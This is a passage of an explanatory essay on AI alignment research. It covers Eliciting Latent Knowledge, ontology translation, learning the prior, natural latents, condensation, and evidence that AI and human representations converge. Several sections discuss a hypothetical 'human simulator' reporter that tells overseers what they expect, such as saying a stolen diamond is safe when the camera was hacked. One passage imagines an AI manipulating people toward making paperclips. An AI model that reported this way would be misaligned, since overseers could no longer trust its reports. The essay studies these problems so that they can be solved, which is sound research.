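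One proposal is to penalise complexity, which should favour the direct translator because it needs only a definition of each concept, while the human simulator needs the whole human model. Developers could increase this advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question. In the example above, a reporter that only located cats would need one definition of 1,000 bits, while a simulator might still need most of the 10,000-bit human model. The proposal can fail with a larger predictor. The human model stays the same length, but the definition can grow with every layer that separates the predictor's variables from ours, for example from rigid objects down to molecules, atoms and fields. Once the definition is longer than the human model, the penalty favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that the definition can't keep growing forever, because the physical world has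 finite complexity, but they think that translation may already be quite complex for existing networks.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" finds a penalty on computation more promising. The predictor has already worked out what is happening, so the direct translator can reuse its results, while the human simulator has to reason through the human model for every question. But if that reasoning is easy for all the training questions, translation can still be slower when the predictor is large enough. The report leaves open whether cleverly chosen questions could prevent this.

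In 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for further ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes 197 entries, 32 of which won prizes. One winning proposal was to require continuity. Suppose a thief blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator reports a theft in each of the first nine and a safe diamond in the tenth. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

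The counterexample is a predictor that stores its view of the world as a set of sentences. Inserting "not" into one of them changes the predictor's state slightly but greatly changes what that state represents. The direct translator's answers would change more abruptly than the simulator's. So the proposal depends on whether the predictor's ontology represents similar situations with similar states, and nobody has found a measure of continuity that reliably avoids this problem.

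Another idea was to reward varied answers. A world in which the diamond is safe and a world in which a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera can produce the same video. The human simulator answers the same way in both, while the direct translator distinguishes them. So developers might reward answers that depend on the predictor's state as well as on the video. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider possible after watching the video, and then describe that world. It would occasionally report a hacked camera, but no more often when the camera really was hacked, so its answers would vary without becoming more accurate.

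ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists conditions that together make the problem hard, including translation of unlimited complexity, a human model much simpler than the predictor's, and tampering that no later observation would reveal. ARC acknowledges that such situations may or may not arise in practice.

### Theory and experiments since 2021

The choice between the two reporters arises even when the AI and its developers share an ontology. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) assumes that both use the same variables and agree on what the questions mean. In one example, an AI learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. The engineer labels all the training examples correctly but would miss subtle faults in harder code, so judging the code and predicting the engineer's verdict work equally well in training. Friedl and colleagues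 prove that a training method that doesn't favor one capable agent over another may produce one that predicts the verdict. If the engineer makes mistakes in training and the AI can learn their pattern, every agent that is optimal under the training objective predicts the verdict.

With perfect labels, however, the theorem shows only that training *may* produce the wrong agent. Real networks have inductive biases that favor some agents over others, so the theorem doesn't settle which agent a real network would become. It also leaves out the added complexity of translating between ontologies, which could affect the outcome.

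A more practical approach is to train on labels of different quality. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes conditioning a language model on different levels of oversight during training. After training, the model is meant to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar idea in 2022, but was concerned that a model could learn how people produce labels at each level and then behave badly at a level that no real labelling process could reach.

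No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether training favours a reporter that translates or one that simulates the human when the AI's ontology differs from ours, although one could easily have been overlooked. A good test would need a predictor whose internal variables the researchers already understood. They could then gradually lengthen the translation, keep the human model fixed, and see whether the reporter switched from translating to simulating.

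### Why the map needs limits

The human simulator is one of many wrong maps. Suppose an AI represents a diamond on a pedestal and an egg in a refrigerator. A map could translate "diamond" as the egg, "pedestal" as the refrigerator and "on" as "in". "The diamond is on the pedestal" would then be true as long as the egg was in the refrigerator, even if a thief had taken the diamond. One labeled case in which the diamond had moved and the egg had not would rule out this map, but a large world model contains many other substitutes.

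If a map between an AI's ontology and a human one may assign words in any way at all, the fact that it makes people's answers true is almost no evidence that it is correct. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", is true under some interpretation. We can make those sentences true of any other collection with the same number of objects by reassigning the words to the new objects.

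A similar result holds for neural networks. Researchers often test whether a network uses a particular algorithm by looking for a map from its internal activity to the algorithm's variables. They use the map to replace one variable with its value from a different input, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect one exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions. These include that every layer of the network keeps all the information about the input, and that the network solves the task.

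Sutter and colleagues also fitted maps to networks that could not do the task they were given. Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters read a sentence that introduced two people and then described one giving something to the other, and they had to name the recipient. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. But with flexible maps, the researchers matched an algorithm for the task perfectly to models of every size while their weights were still random.

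Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the complexity needed for a perfect match fell during training. A match therefore gives some information about the network if the map is simple, but may give none if the map is complex. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be allowed to be. They also point out that their theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data, and that the map may overfit badly.

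### Whose vocabulary should measure the map?

When researchers allow only linear maps from a network's features to human concepts, they measure simplicity relative to those features. Suppose a human concept is the product of two quantities. Recovering it takes only a linear map if the network stores the product, but a nonlinear one if the network stores the two quantities separately. The limit therefore favours human concepts that the network already represents directly. A reporter trained as part of an AI has the same bias, because the AI's inductive bias determines which maps are easy to learn.

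People could instead look for a map that is short in human language. Christiano suggested writing part of c in a form that people can read, since the map leads to human concepts. But a description of the map also has to cover the states it starts from, which belong to the AI's ontology. People might have to learn words for the AI's unfamiliar concepts before they could describe the map briefly in English.

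Even if the person and the machine on the staircase used the same vocabulary to describe maps, the simplest map could be wrong. The machine has features for the upstairs switch (*a*) and the lamp (*d*), and needs a map to the person's feature for the downstairs switch (*b*). The correct map, *a* XOR *d*, takes four literals. While the upstairs switch is down, the map "*b* is *d*" also fits every label, and it takes only one literal. It is also shorter in the person's vocabulary, where the correct map is "*d* is *a* XOR *b*". Choosing the simplest map would therefore repeat the machine's earlier mistake of choosing the simplest rule.

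Unlabelled observations can correct this mistake. Suppose the person can see the upstairs switch and the lamp and knows how the wiring works. When the upstairs switch is up and the lamp is on, the wrong map implies that both switches are up. But the person's model predicts that the lamp is then off. So we can reject the map by requiring every translated state to predict what the person actually observes:

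O(c(s′)) = O′(s′).

This would also rule out the map that confuses the diamond with the egg, because the camera would show an empty pedestal. But it can't rule out the indirect map, which selects only histories that fit the video. The human simulator is therefore harder to distinguish from the direct translator than an arbitrary reassignment of words is.

### Davidson's objection to untranslatable schemes

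So far we have assumed that a correct map exists. Donald Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that the idea of a conceptual scheme we could never translate makes no sense. He considered a language that fits all the evidence as well as ours does but that we can't translate. He argued that fitting all the evidence means being true, so the language would be largely true but untranslatable. But we understand what makes a foreign sentence true by translating it. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson concluded that without any translation, we would have no reason to think we had found a conceptual scheme.

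An AI predictor poses some difficulty for this argument. We can compare its forecasts with later videos without translating any of its internal states, so we can have good evidence that it models the world. Davidson could reply that accurate forecasts don't amount to having concepts. But the reporter problem doesn't depend on that dispute, since it requires only that the predictor's state contain information about the thief. The predictor is also at least partly translatable, because its forecasts are videos that people can watch.

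Davidson thought partial failures of translation were possible but hard to tell apart from disagreements about the facts. If a friend calls a passing ketch a yawl (two similar kinds of sailing boat), he may have seen it badly or may use the word differently. To interpret him at all, we have to assume he is right about most things. This principle of charity needs care when the speaker is an AI. If we chose whichever map made the AI's reports agree with our beliefs most often, we would favour the human simulator. Davidson wanted interpreters to allow for disagreements they could explain, but we can't yet explain our disagreement with an AI that knows about an undetectable theft.

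A stronger reply is that a translation can exist and still be hard to learn. Christiano and colleagues assume that a direct translation exists in all their main counterexamples. In the earlier calculation, c existed but took 20,000 bits to describe, so a preference for short descriptions still favored the 10,000-bit alternative. A theorem that guarantees a translation would not solve the training problem unless it also limited how hard the translation was to learn.

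Some questions may also have no translation. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the AI's world model. Davidson's argument against a wholly alien conceptual scheme doesn't rule out isolated gaps of this kind.

### Learning the prior

A translation map does not change the network's preference among rules. In 2020 Christiano proposed replacing that preference with a person's, a method he called *learning the prior*. Suppose we have labelled photographs of dogs in which every husky stands on snow, and we want to classify new photographs, some of which show huskies on grass. A network might learn the rule "if the lower half is mostly white, it is a husky". Most people would think this rule silly and prefer "a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog", even if they had never seen a husky.

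The method searches for background information Z, such as a written guide to dog breeds, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z).

Prior(Z) measures how plausible people find the guide before they see the labelled photographs. P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give label y for photograph x if they assumed the guide was true. People then use the best guide to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a network trained on this sample predicts their labels for the rest. Human judgement handles the change from snow to grass, so the network, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains, only has to label photographs of the same kind as its training examples.

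This proposal deals more directly with the difference in vocabulary than the others in this section, because it uses a human ordering of rules. But a better fit to the labels can outweigh people's preferences. Suppose people think the wolf-like description is 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule. If both fit the labels equally well, the odds favour the description by 1,000 to 1. If the snow rule gives each of 1,000 labels a probability 1 per cent higher, that multiplies its odds by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, so the odds favour the snow rule by about 21 to 1. A guide that described the dog and mentioned that huskies often appear on snow might do better than both, but the search would have to find it.

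Using a network to imitate people also leaves a risk of rare failures. Suppose the network gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 cases on average. It has a 90 per cent chance of giving no such answer in 1,000 training cases, and a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in the next 10,000. Christiano accepted that training on a random sample limits only the average error, and that rare failures need a separate solution.

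The greatest difficulty is representing Z. A few pages can describe dog breeds but can't contain everything a large network learns from billions of examples. Christiano first suggested that Z could be as large as a library, with AI systems helping people find and use the relevant parts. People would then have to judge how plausible a text was without ever being able to read all of it. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he later came to think that Z would have to resemble the structure of an ordinary network. Alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving thought in 2022 that Z would probably end up as a network's weights. Beth Barnes, who also worked on the idea, said in an interview that researchers did not have "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work".

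If Z resembles a network, people have to interpret it before they can judge it, which brings back the problem of translation. Christiano and colleagues raised a similar counterexample. The Z that predicts best might not contain familiar variables such as "diamond", and then people would have no obvious way to use it to tell whether the diamond was safe. Learning the prior therefore looks most useful where people can already state good rules in their own words, as they can for dogs.

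### Could a mismatch be harmless?

Christiano also gave a reason why an ontology mismatch might not be fatal by itself. Suppose an AI builds tiny machines that people have no concept of. After translation, everything might look normal because c leaves the machines out. But if the machines harm us, he argued, they must eventually have effects that we can describe. They might slightly alter events in people's brains so that people gradually choose to make more paperclips. The separate events would look random to us, but the AI could tell us that together they favoured paperclips. We would then have a reason to object without understanding the machines.

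He held this view tentatively and attached some conditions. People need to be roughly competitive with their AI in other respects, and they need to stay safe long enough to learn about what they don't yet understand. They also need honest answers about long-term effects, but a human simulator will report that all is well if the machines also hack the cameras. Although his argument makes missing concepts less worrying, it depends on finding a direct translator for the concepts we do have.

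It also leaves open how our concepts apply to new cases. Suppose Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will never make her ill. The map c must classify her as "sick" or "not sick", although the human concept may not settle which is right. Christiano and colleagues avoid such cases by considering only questions with unambiguous answers. But a translation map that covered every case would have to classify a ventilated patient with no brain function as alive or not alive, which would extend the concept. Christiano suggested that an AI could describe the details instead of forcing them into one of our categories. It could report what the bacteria were doing, or which of the patient's functions remained, and let people decide what to call it.

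## Theorems on when two learners must share concepts

Translation would be a smaller problem if people and AI systems were bound to learn some of the same concepts. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, many different minds in the same environment will use roughly the same concepts, because the environment makes some summaries of it more useful than others. If the hypothesis is true, a capable AI should already have something close to many of our concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's under certain conditions, though it doesn't prove the hypothesis itself.

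### Natural latents

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with *latent variables*, which are quantities they don't observe directly but posit to explain what they do observe. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but their latent variables may be completely different.

In a sealed box of gas that has settled to an even temperature Λ, let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated regions. The temperature meets two conditions, at least very nearly.

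- *Mediation*: once we know the temperature, the details of one region tell us nothing more about the other. In symbols, P(x₁, x₂ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) P(x₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either region alone is enough to work out the temperature, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The complete state of the first region meets only the mediation condition, since nobody could work it out from the second region. Whether the gas is above 20 degrees is redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because the two regions still share information about the exact temperature.

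The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, but for variables with finitely many values a short calculation is enough. Let M be a mediator and R a redundant variable, and suppose M has the value m. The two parts are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both are equal to R, so for any value r,

P(R = r | m) = P(f₁(X₁) = r | m) × P(f₂(X₂) = r | m) = P(R = r | m)².

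Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Each value of M therefore leaves exactly one possible value of R.

Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses to explain the connection between the parts, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's is a mediator, so his determines hers. Conversely, suppose Alice has this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could equally use X₂, so hers must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant.

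If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each one's latent determines the other's. Likewise, if an old theory used a natural latent to predict two parts of the world correctly, any later theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains the connection between those parts must contain enough information to recover that latent. This would account for the survival of temperature as a physical quantity, though not for the sensation of warmth, which Armstrong counted as its other successor.

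### When the conditions hold only roughly

Real latents seldom meet the conditions exactly, so the approximate version matters more in practice. Let H(R | M) be the number of bits of uncertainty about R that remain once we know M, and let I(X₁; X₂ | M) be the number of bits of information that the two parts still share. Then

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

The first term on the right is zero if M mediates perfectly, and the other two are zero if R is perfectly redundant. Small failures of either condition therefore lead only to a small uncertainty about R.

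Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which for a coin is the more common side, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median as the first. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. A rough check gives about the same answer. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This has a probability of 0.06, and the uncertainty in that case is about one bit.

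The general bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so the bias almost determines the median. Carol can compute the first median exactly from the first batch, so one of the two redundancy terms is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits.

The median is still a poor natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, because each gives a good estimate of the bias, and the median accounts for less than one of those bits. The bias is a better candidate, but no finite number of flips determines it exactly. Only a rounded value can be recovered reliably from either batch, and the batches remain slightly dependent given that value.

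### The assumptions

Alice and Bob must first agree on their predictions, though only about the observations in question. Even this is a demanding condition for an AI whose purpose is to predict better than people do. If a model forecasts storms better than any meteorologist, it gives different probabilities than meteorologists do to combinations of today's and tomorrow's weather, so the theorem does not apply to those two observations.

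The guarantee also covers only the cases that the shared predictions cover. Before ventilators, "has a pulse" and "has a working brain" practically determined each other, but that didn't settle whether the ventilator patients of the 1950s who had a pulse and no brain function were alive. Even if the predictions include unusual cases, an average measured in bits gives them little weight. Suppose one patient in 10,000 is on a ventilator with no brain function, and two definitions of "alive" disagree about exactly those patients. Knowing whether a patient is alive under one definition then leaves at most 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the other, which is about one eightieth of the bound in the coin example. Two concepts can therefore meet a very strict approximate guarantee and still disagree about every case likely to be disputed in court.

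The second assumption is that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide their observations into parts. The choice affects which latents are natural. For example, the bias of a die is close to natural when 1,000 rolls are divided into two batches of 500, since each batch gives a good estimate of the bias, but not when each roll is a separate part, since a single roll gives very little information about it. Wentworth and Lorell recommend using a few large parts because their error bounds grow with the number of parts. But the theorem doesn't specify how to divide the observations, and two agents with different ontologies might divide them differently.

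A natural latent also has to exist, and an exact one exists only if the parts are independent given some quantity that can be read with certainty from each of them. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair bits that match 90 per cent of the time. They are not independent, and no varying quantity can be read with certainty from both, so they have no exact natural latent. The approximate ones are poor. If we use X₁ as the latent, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it remain after we see X₂. A constant can be read with certainty from either bit, but it leaves the 0.53 bits of information they share unexplained.

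Physics has better examples. If a system scrambles everything about its state over time except a conserved quantity such as energy, that quantity is an approximate natural latent between the system's early and late states. Whether concepts like "sick", "fair" or "alive" correspond to natural latents is an empirical question.

Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem shows only that Bob's latents determine it, so he may not have a separate concept for it. Wentworth and Lorell give two plausible reasons to expect that he often would, though neither is part of the proof. First, a natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains all its information, so a system whose predictions have to go through a narrow channel will tend to pass on the natural latent. Second, it is the largest redundant variable, so a system that has to work even when it loses some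 of its inputs will tend to keep track of it.

### Back to the staircase

The theorem applies to the two switches and the lamp. Let *a* and *b* be the positions of the upstairs and downstairs switches. The positions are independent, and each switch is up half the time. As before, the lamp *d* is on when exactly one switch is up.

Suppose Alice and Bob have a set of photographs of the downstairs hall, each showing *b* along with irrelevant details that vary independently. Another set, taken upstairs, shows *a* in the same way. Then *b* is a natural latent over the downstairs photographs, because each one reveals it and they have nothing else in common. *d* fails both conditions. A downstairs photograph doesn't show the upstairs switch, so it leaves *d* completely uncertain. And if we know only *d*, the downstairs photographs still share one bit of information. The machine may still use *a*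 and *d* as its primitives, but whatever it uses to explain the resemblance among the downstairs photographs has to determine *b*.

Here we can use the theorem to rank *b* above *d*, which we could not do with description length without choosing a vocabulary. But this ranking depends on what the photographs show. If a third set shows only the lamp, *d* is natural over that set in the same way. If there are photographs of the upstairs switch and the lamp but none of the downstairs switch, *d* is natural over some of them and *b* over none. The original machine was in roughly this position, since its camera pointed at the upstairs switch and the lamp.

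The result changes again if every photograph shows both switches. Each photograph then reveals the pair (*a*, *b*), and the pair explains everything the photographs have in common, so it is natural. On its own, *b* is redundant but doesn't mediate, because photographs with the same *b* still share *a*. The same is true of *d*. The pair (*a*, *d*) is as natural as (*a*, *b*), and so is a list that numbers the four states from 1 to 4 in any of the 24 orders. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to distinguish the same four states, but it doesn't favor either *b* or *d*. Müller's renamings raised the same problem for description length.

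### Condensation

A single natural latent can't describe data with several overlapping patterns, such as a set of photographs in which some share a room, some share a season and all share a camera. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat published a more general theory called *condensation*, in which each latent has its own range of observations. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with the example of an information desk. Clerks answer questions from a fixed list by looking in notebooks, and each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A guest asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The notebooks are judged only by how much text the clerk has to fetch. A notebook on differential equations might have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If its contents were copied into two separate notebooks, the clerk would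 fetch the same text twice whenever a guest asked about both.

In the probabilistic version, the answers are *given variables* X₁, X₂ and so on, and the notebooks are latent variables. Let Y_S be the latent with the set of tags S. Every given variable must be recoverable from the latents tagged with it. The *conditioned score* for a set of questions A is

χ(A) = Σ H(Y_S | every Y_T whose tags include all of S and at least one more),

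where the sum covers every S that shares at least one tag with A. Each notebook counts only for what it adds to the broader ones, because a clerk who fetches it always fetches those too. The score can never be lower than H(X_A), the number of bits needed to record the answers themselves. A condensation is *perfect* if the score equals this minimum for every possible set of questions.

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, gives a small example in which a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then drawn independently, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. This makes four bits, one for the topic and one for each word. The table compares three of Kirchner's ways of storing these bits against a single compressed file.

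| Question about | Fewest bits possible | Everything in one file | Each word stored whole | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| all three words | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The single file compresses the whole as well as possible, but it is wasteful for anyone who wants only part of it. Storing each word in full repeats the topic. Only the arrangement that stores the topic separately and files it under all three words reaches the minimum whichever words are wanted. Description length alone does not distinguish this arrangement from the single file, since both take four bits.

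Perfect condensation is possible only if every latent can be recovered from any single given variable it contributes to, as we can tell from "cat" alone that the topic is animals. Once we know the broader latents, whose tags include all of a latent's own, that latent must also be independent of every other latent except the narrower ones, whose tags are all among its own. Together with the rule that the latents can reproduce the given variables, these conditions are sufficient.

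Eisenstat's main theorem compares two condensations of the same given variables. For any set of tags, it considers all the latents in each condensation that carry at least those tags. If both condensations are perfect, these two collections determine each other. Only the whole collections have to agree, so information may sit at slightly different levels in the two systems. When the scores are only close to the minimum, some information may also end up in neighbouring latents. The theorem then limits how uncertain one system's latents can be given a somewhat wider collection from the other.

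Natural latents are a special case. Given a natural latent, we can file it under every observation, file each observation under its own tag and leave all other notebooks empty. This condensation is perfect if the latent is exactly natural, and good if it is approximately so. Applying Eisenstat's theorem to two such condensations gives back the result that two natural latents determine each other. Conversely, we can take any group of given variables in a good condensation and combine all the latents that contribute to more than one of them. The combined latent mediates between the variables and can be recovered from all but one of them. It is a full natural latent if nearly everything the variables share is filed under the entire group, with no smaller patterns inside it.

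Condensation also favours *b* when half the photographs show one switch and half show the other. A machine that filed *d* under the downstairs photographs would also have to fetch *a* to answer any question about them, reading one extra bit each time. But suppose the given variables are *a*, *b* and *d*. Any two of them are independent, so if each takes only one bit on its own, no notebook can hold anything useful for two of them. A question about all three then takes three bits, although two would be enough. So no perfect condensation exists, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one pair of primitives to another. Demski has this kind of case in mind when warning that perfect condensation may be impossible, even approximately, because *interaction information* can be negative. Roughly, this means that learning one variable can make two others more dependent, as happens to the two independent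 switches when someone sees whether the lamp is on.

Demski raises several doubts about condensation as a model of thinking. Like many idealised models of reasoning, it ignores computing time, whereas a transformer's difficulty with a rule like parity depends heavily on how much it can compute before answering. The theory also assumes that guests ask several questions at once. If they asked one at a time, the most efficient system would keep a separate compressed notebook for each answer, with no shared concepts. Demski finds it hard to justify the assumption except by the results it gives, and suggests that penalising storage as well might lead to a better theory.

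Condensation still requires some initial agreement. Its given variables may be raw observations or concepts that the agents already have. *Condensation & Relevance* (Demski, 2026) describes both theories as starting from a few variables that two agents share, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and deriving the rest. Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and hopes to explain what agents share without assuming a single correct way to represent the world. But Demski points out that the current mathematics does identify a correct set of latents, up to relabelling, whenever its conditions hold.

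### Overlapping scales and random walks

In most real data sets, a single observation doesn't reveal every latent behind it. Eisenstat has therefore worked out a looser condition, *almost perfect condensation*, which only requires that each latent can be recovered from any sufficiently large number of the observations it affects. For example, there might be many dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice. One sum gives little information about either die, but many sums involving the same die can reveal its bias.

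Eisenstat also defines a set of latents as *well separated* if any two of them affect sufficiently different sets of observations. If two almost perfect condensations are both well separated, each latent in one should have a single counterpart in the other. If neither is well separated, each latent in one should still be determined by a small set of latents in the other. He reported in 2026 that such theorems can be proved, but had not yet published full statements of them.

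In the same year, he explained why even this condition is too strict for many interesting cases. Suppose the observations are the colours of points in a picture of a tree, with one latent for the tree's overall position and shape and another for the details of a large branch. To recover the tree's shape, we may need to look at the branch. But to keep the two latents apart, we must be able to recover the tree's shape without looking at the branch. This is easy if the branch is tiny compared with the tree, but hard if the branch makes up a third of the tree. The definition uses the same threshold for both purposes, so it works best when patterns come in clearly different sizes.

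Counting observations can also mislead, because a hundred clustered points reveal less about a region's shape than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a coverage rule, such as requiring every point of the region to lie near an observed point. The theorem then depends on the choice of rule, and he would like that choice to be approximately unique too.

A random walk gives a cleaner example of overlapping scales. A walker moves one step up or down at random 1,000 times, and two people summarise the path. Each records the walker's position at a time near the middle, then does the same within each half, and so on. The walk's future depends only on its present position, so each record splits the path into independent pieces, and both summaries meet the independence condition exactly. But if the first person starts with step 500 and the second with step 480, the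 two positions typically differ by four or five, so neither person's most important latent determines the other's. The second person can still work out the position at step 500 to within about one step from finer records, such as those for steps 498 and 502.

The two people share no exact concept of "the middle of the walk", but each can reconstruct the other's concept from a few of their own. Eisenstat thinks this weaker relation may be the best available here, and physicists find something similar when they summarise a magnet that has patterns at every scale. If human concepts are more like cut points on a walk than like the topic in Kirchner's example, we should expect an AI with slightly different concepts to need a few of them to reconstruct each of ours.

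### A version with programs in place of probabilities

Both theories, as stated so far, assume that the two agents agree on probabilities. Another version of condensation measures notebooks by Kolmogorov complexity. The notebooks are strings of bits, a program reads them and prints the observations, and the score is the total length of the strings needed for a given set of observations. The theory can then handle one body of data without first choosing a probability for every other body of data that might have occurred.

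*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* illustrates this with a picture of two red squares on a black background. A good condensation has one string for "red square", one for each particular square, and a main program that includes the background colour. Printing a single red pixel requires the main program, the "red square" string and the string for that pixel's square, which gives a poor score because the output is so small. The same program and strings print every pixel of that square, so the score for the whole square is close to the minimum. The concept "red square" is worth storing separately because it is needed to print both squares.

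This simple version fails on a random string of bits in which 70 per cent are 1s. Ideally, one notebook would record the 70 per cent, and each bit of the string would then take only 0.88 bits on average. But a notebook can't contain less than one whole bit, so recording the 70 per cent saves nothing and the theory gives no reason to do it. One repair is to group many bits into a single observation, but questions about only a few of them then score poorly. In *Condensation & Relevance*, Demski instead suggests symbols of variable length, with −log₂ p bits for a symbol of probability p. A 1 would then take 0.51 bits and a 0 would take 1.74. Eisenstat has a similar idea, in which the broadest notebook assigns a probability to the contents of the others.

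Researchers have so far written out the proof of agreement for only a few small arrangements of strings, and its error terms typically grow with the logarithm of the strings' length. Kolmogorov complexity also reintroduces the choice of universal machine, and that choice alone can reverse the order of *b* and *d*.

### A first attempt on language models

Eisenstat's theory defines a good condensation but gives no method for finding one. Kirchner tried using features from small language models as the notebooks and filed each under the word positions it correlated with. On one data set with seven hidden yes-or-no concepts, each true 15 per cent of the time, features from a sparse autoencoder got 86 per cent of the way from the score for storing each word whole to the best possible score. Features from *principal component analysis*, an older method that finds the directions in which the data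 vary most, did much worse.

The order reversed when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared first in a sequence. Each of the autoencoder's features picked out a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", so it was active on about 2 per cent of inputs. Four such features can carry at most 0.6 bits. The other method's features were each active on about 20 per cent of inputs, and four of those can carry up to 2.9 bits. Neither method was better in general, because the score depended on whether the form of the features suited the concept.

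These experiments used the score to compare methods and did not test the claim that good condensations agree. Kirchner proposes testing that claim directly by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they assign the same information to the same words.

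## Evidence on whether AI and human representations converge

Researchers can't easily check directly whether real networks meet the conditions of these theorems, so most have instead measured how similar the networks' internal representations are. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, objectives and kinds of input differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows, and networks trained on either one learn to represent the same underlying world.

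Huh and colleagues compared the relations between items in two networks. Comparing the networks' numbers one by one would be uninformative, since one network may use 768 numbers for each item and another 4,096, in no particular order. The researchers gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, and they did the same for each caption in the language model. If the lists for a lighthouse picture and its caption have four items in common, the lighthouse scores 0.4. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average over all the items. They calculated it for every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other, and reported the highest value.

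Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher with vision models, and better vision models scored higher with language models. But the scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. This is far above the average of about 0.01 (10/1,023) expected for two unrelated models, but also far from full agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

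They also compared 78 vision models with one another, using 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 other classification tasks resembled one another more than the weaker models did. Sixty of the 78 were versions of one design, ResNet, trained by similar methods on different image collections. The result is therefore better evidence about differences in training data than about differences in design.

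### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. One is that the more tasks a representation has to work for, the more constraints it must meet, so fewer representations remain possible as tasks and data accumulate. Another is that if one representation is best, large networks are more likely than small ones to be able to express it, and so to end up with the same one.

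Larger networks could also diverge, because they can fit the same data in many complicated ways that small ones can't express. The third proposed cause of convergence is a preference for simple solutions, which would be stronger in larger networks and keep them from drifting apart. This would work only among learners that find the same things simple. Networks of similar design may well do so. But people and transformers differ in which copying task they find easier, so a preference for simplicity could make networks more like each other without making them more like us.

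For an idealised world, Huh and colleagues can calculate what networks would converge to. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, its best representation f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b turn up within the same short period. The logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information* of a and b. If ventilators and hospital beds each appear in 1 per cent of periods and appear together in 0.5 per cent, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Now suppose that each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share either. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for sentences, so a network trained on pictures and a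 network trained on sentences learn the same table of similarities.

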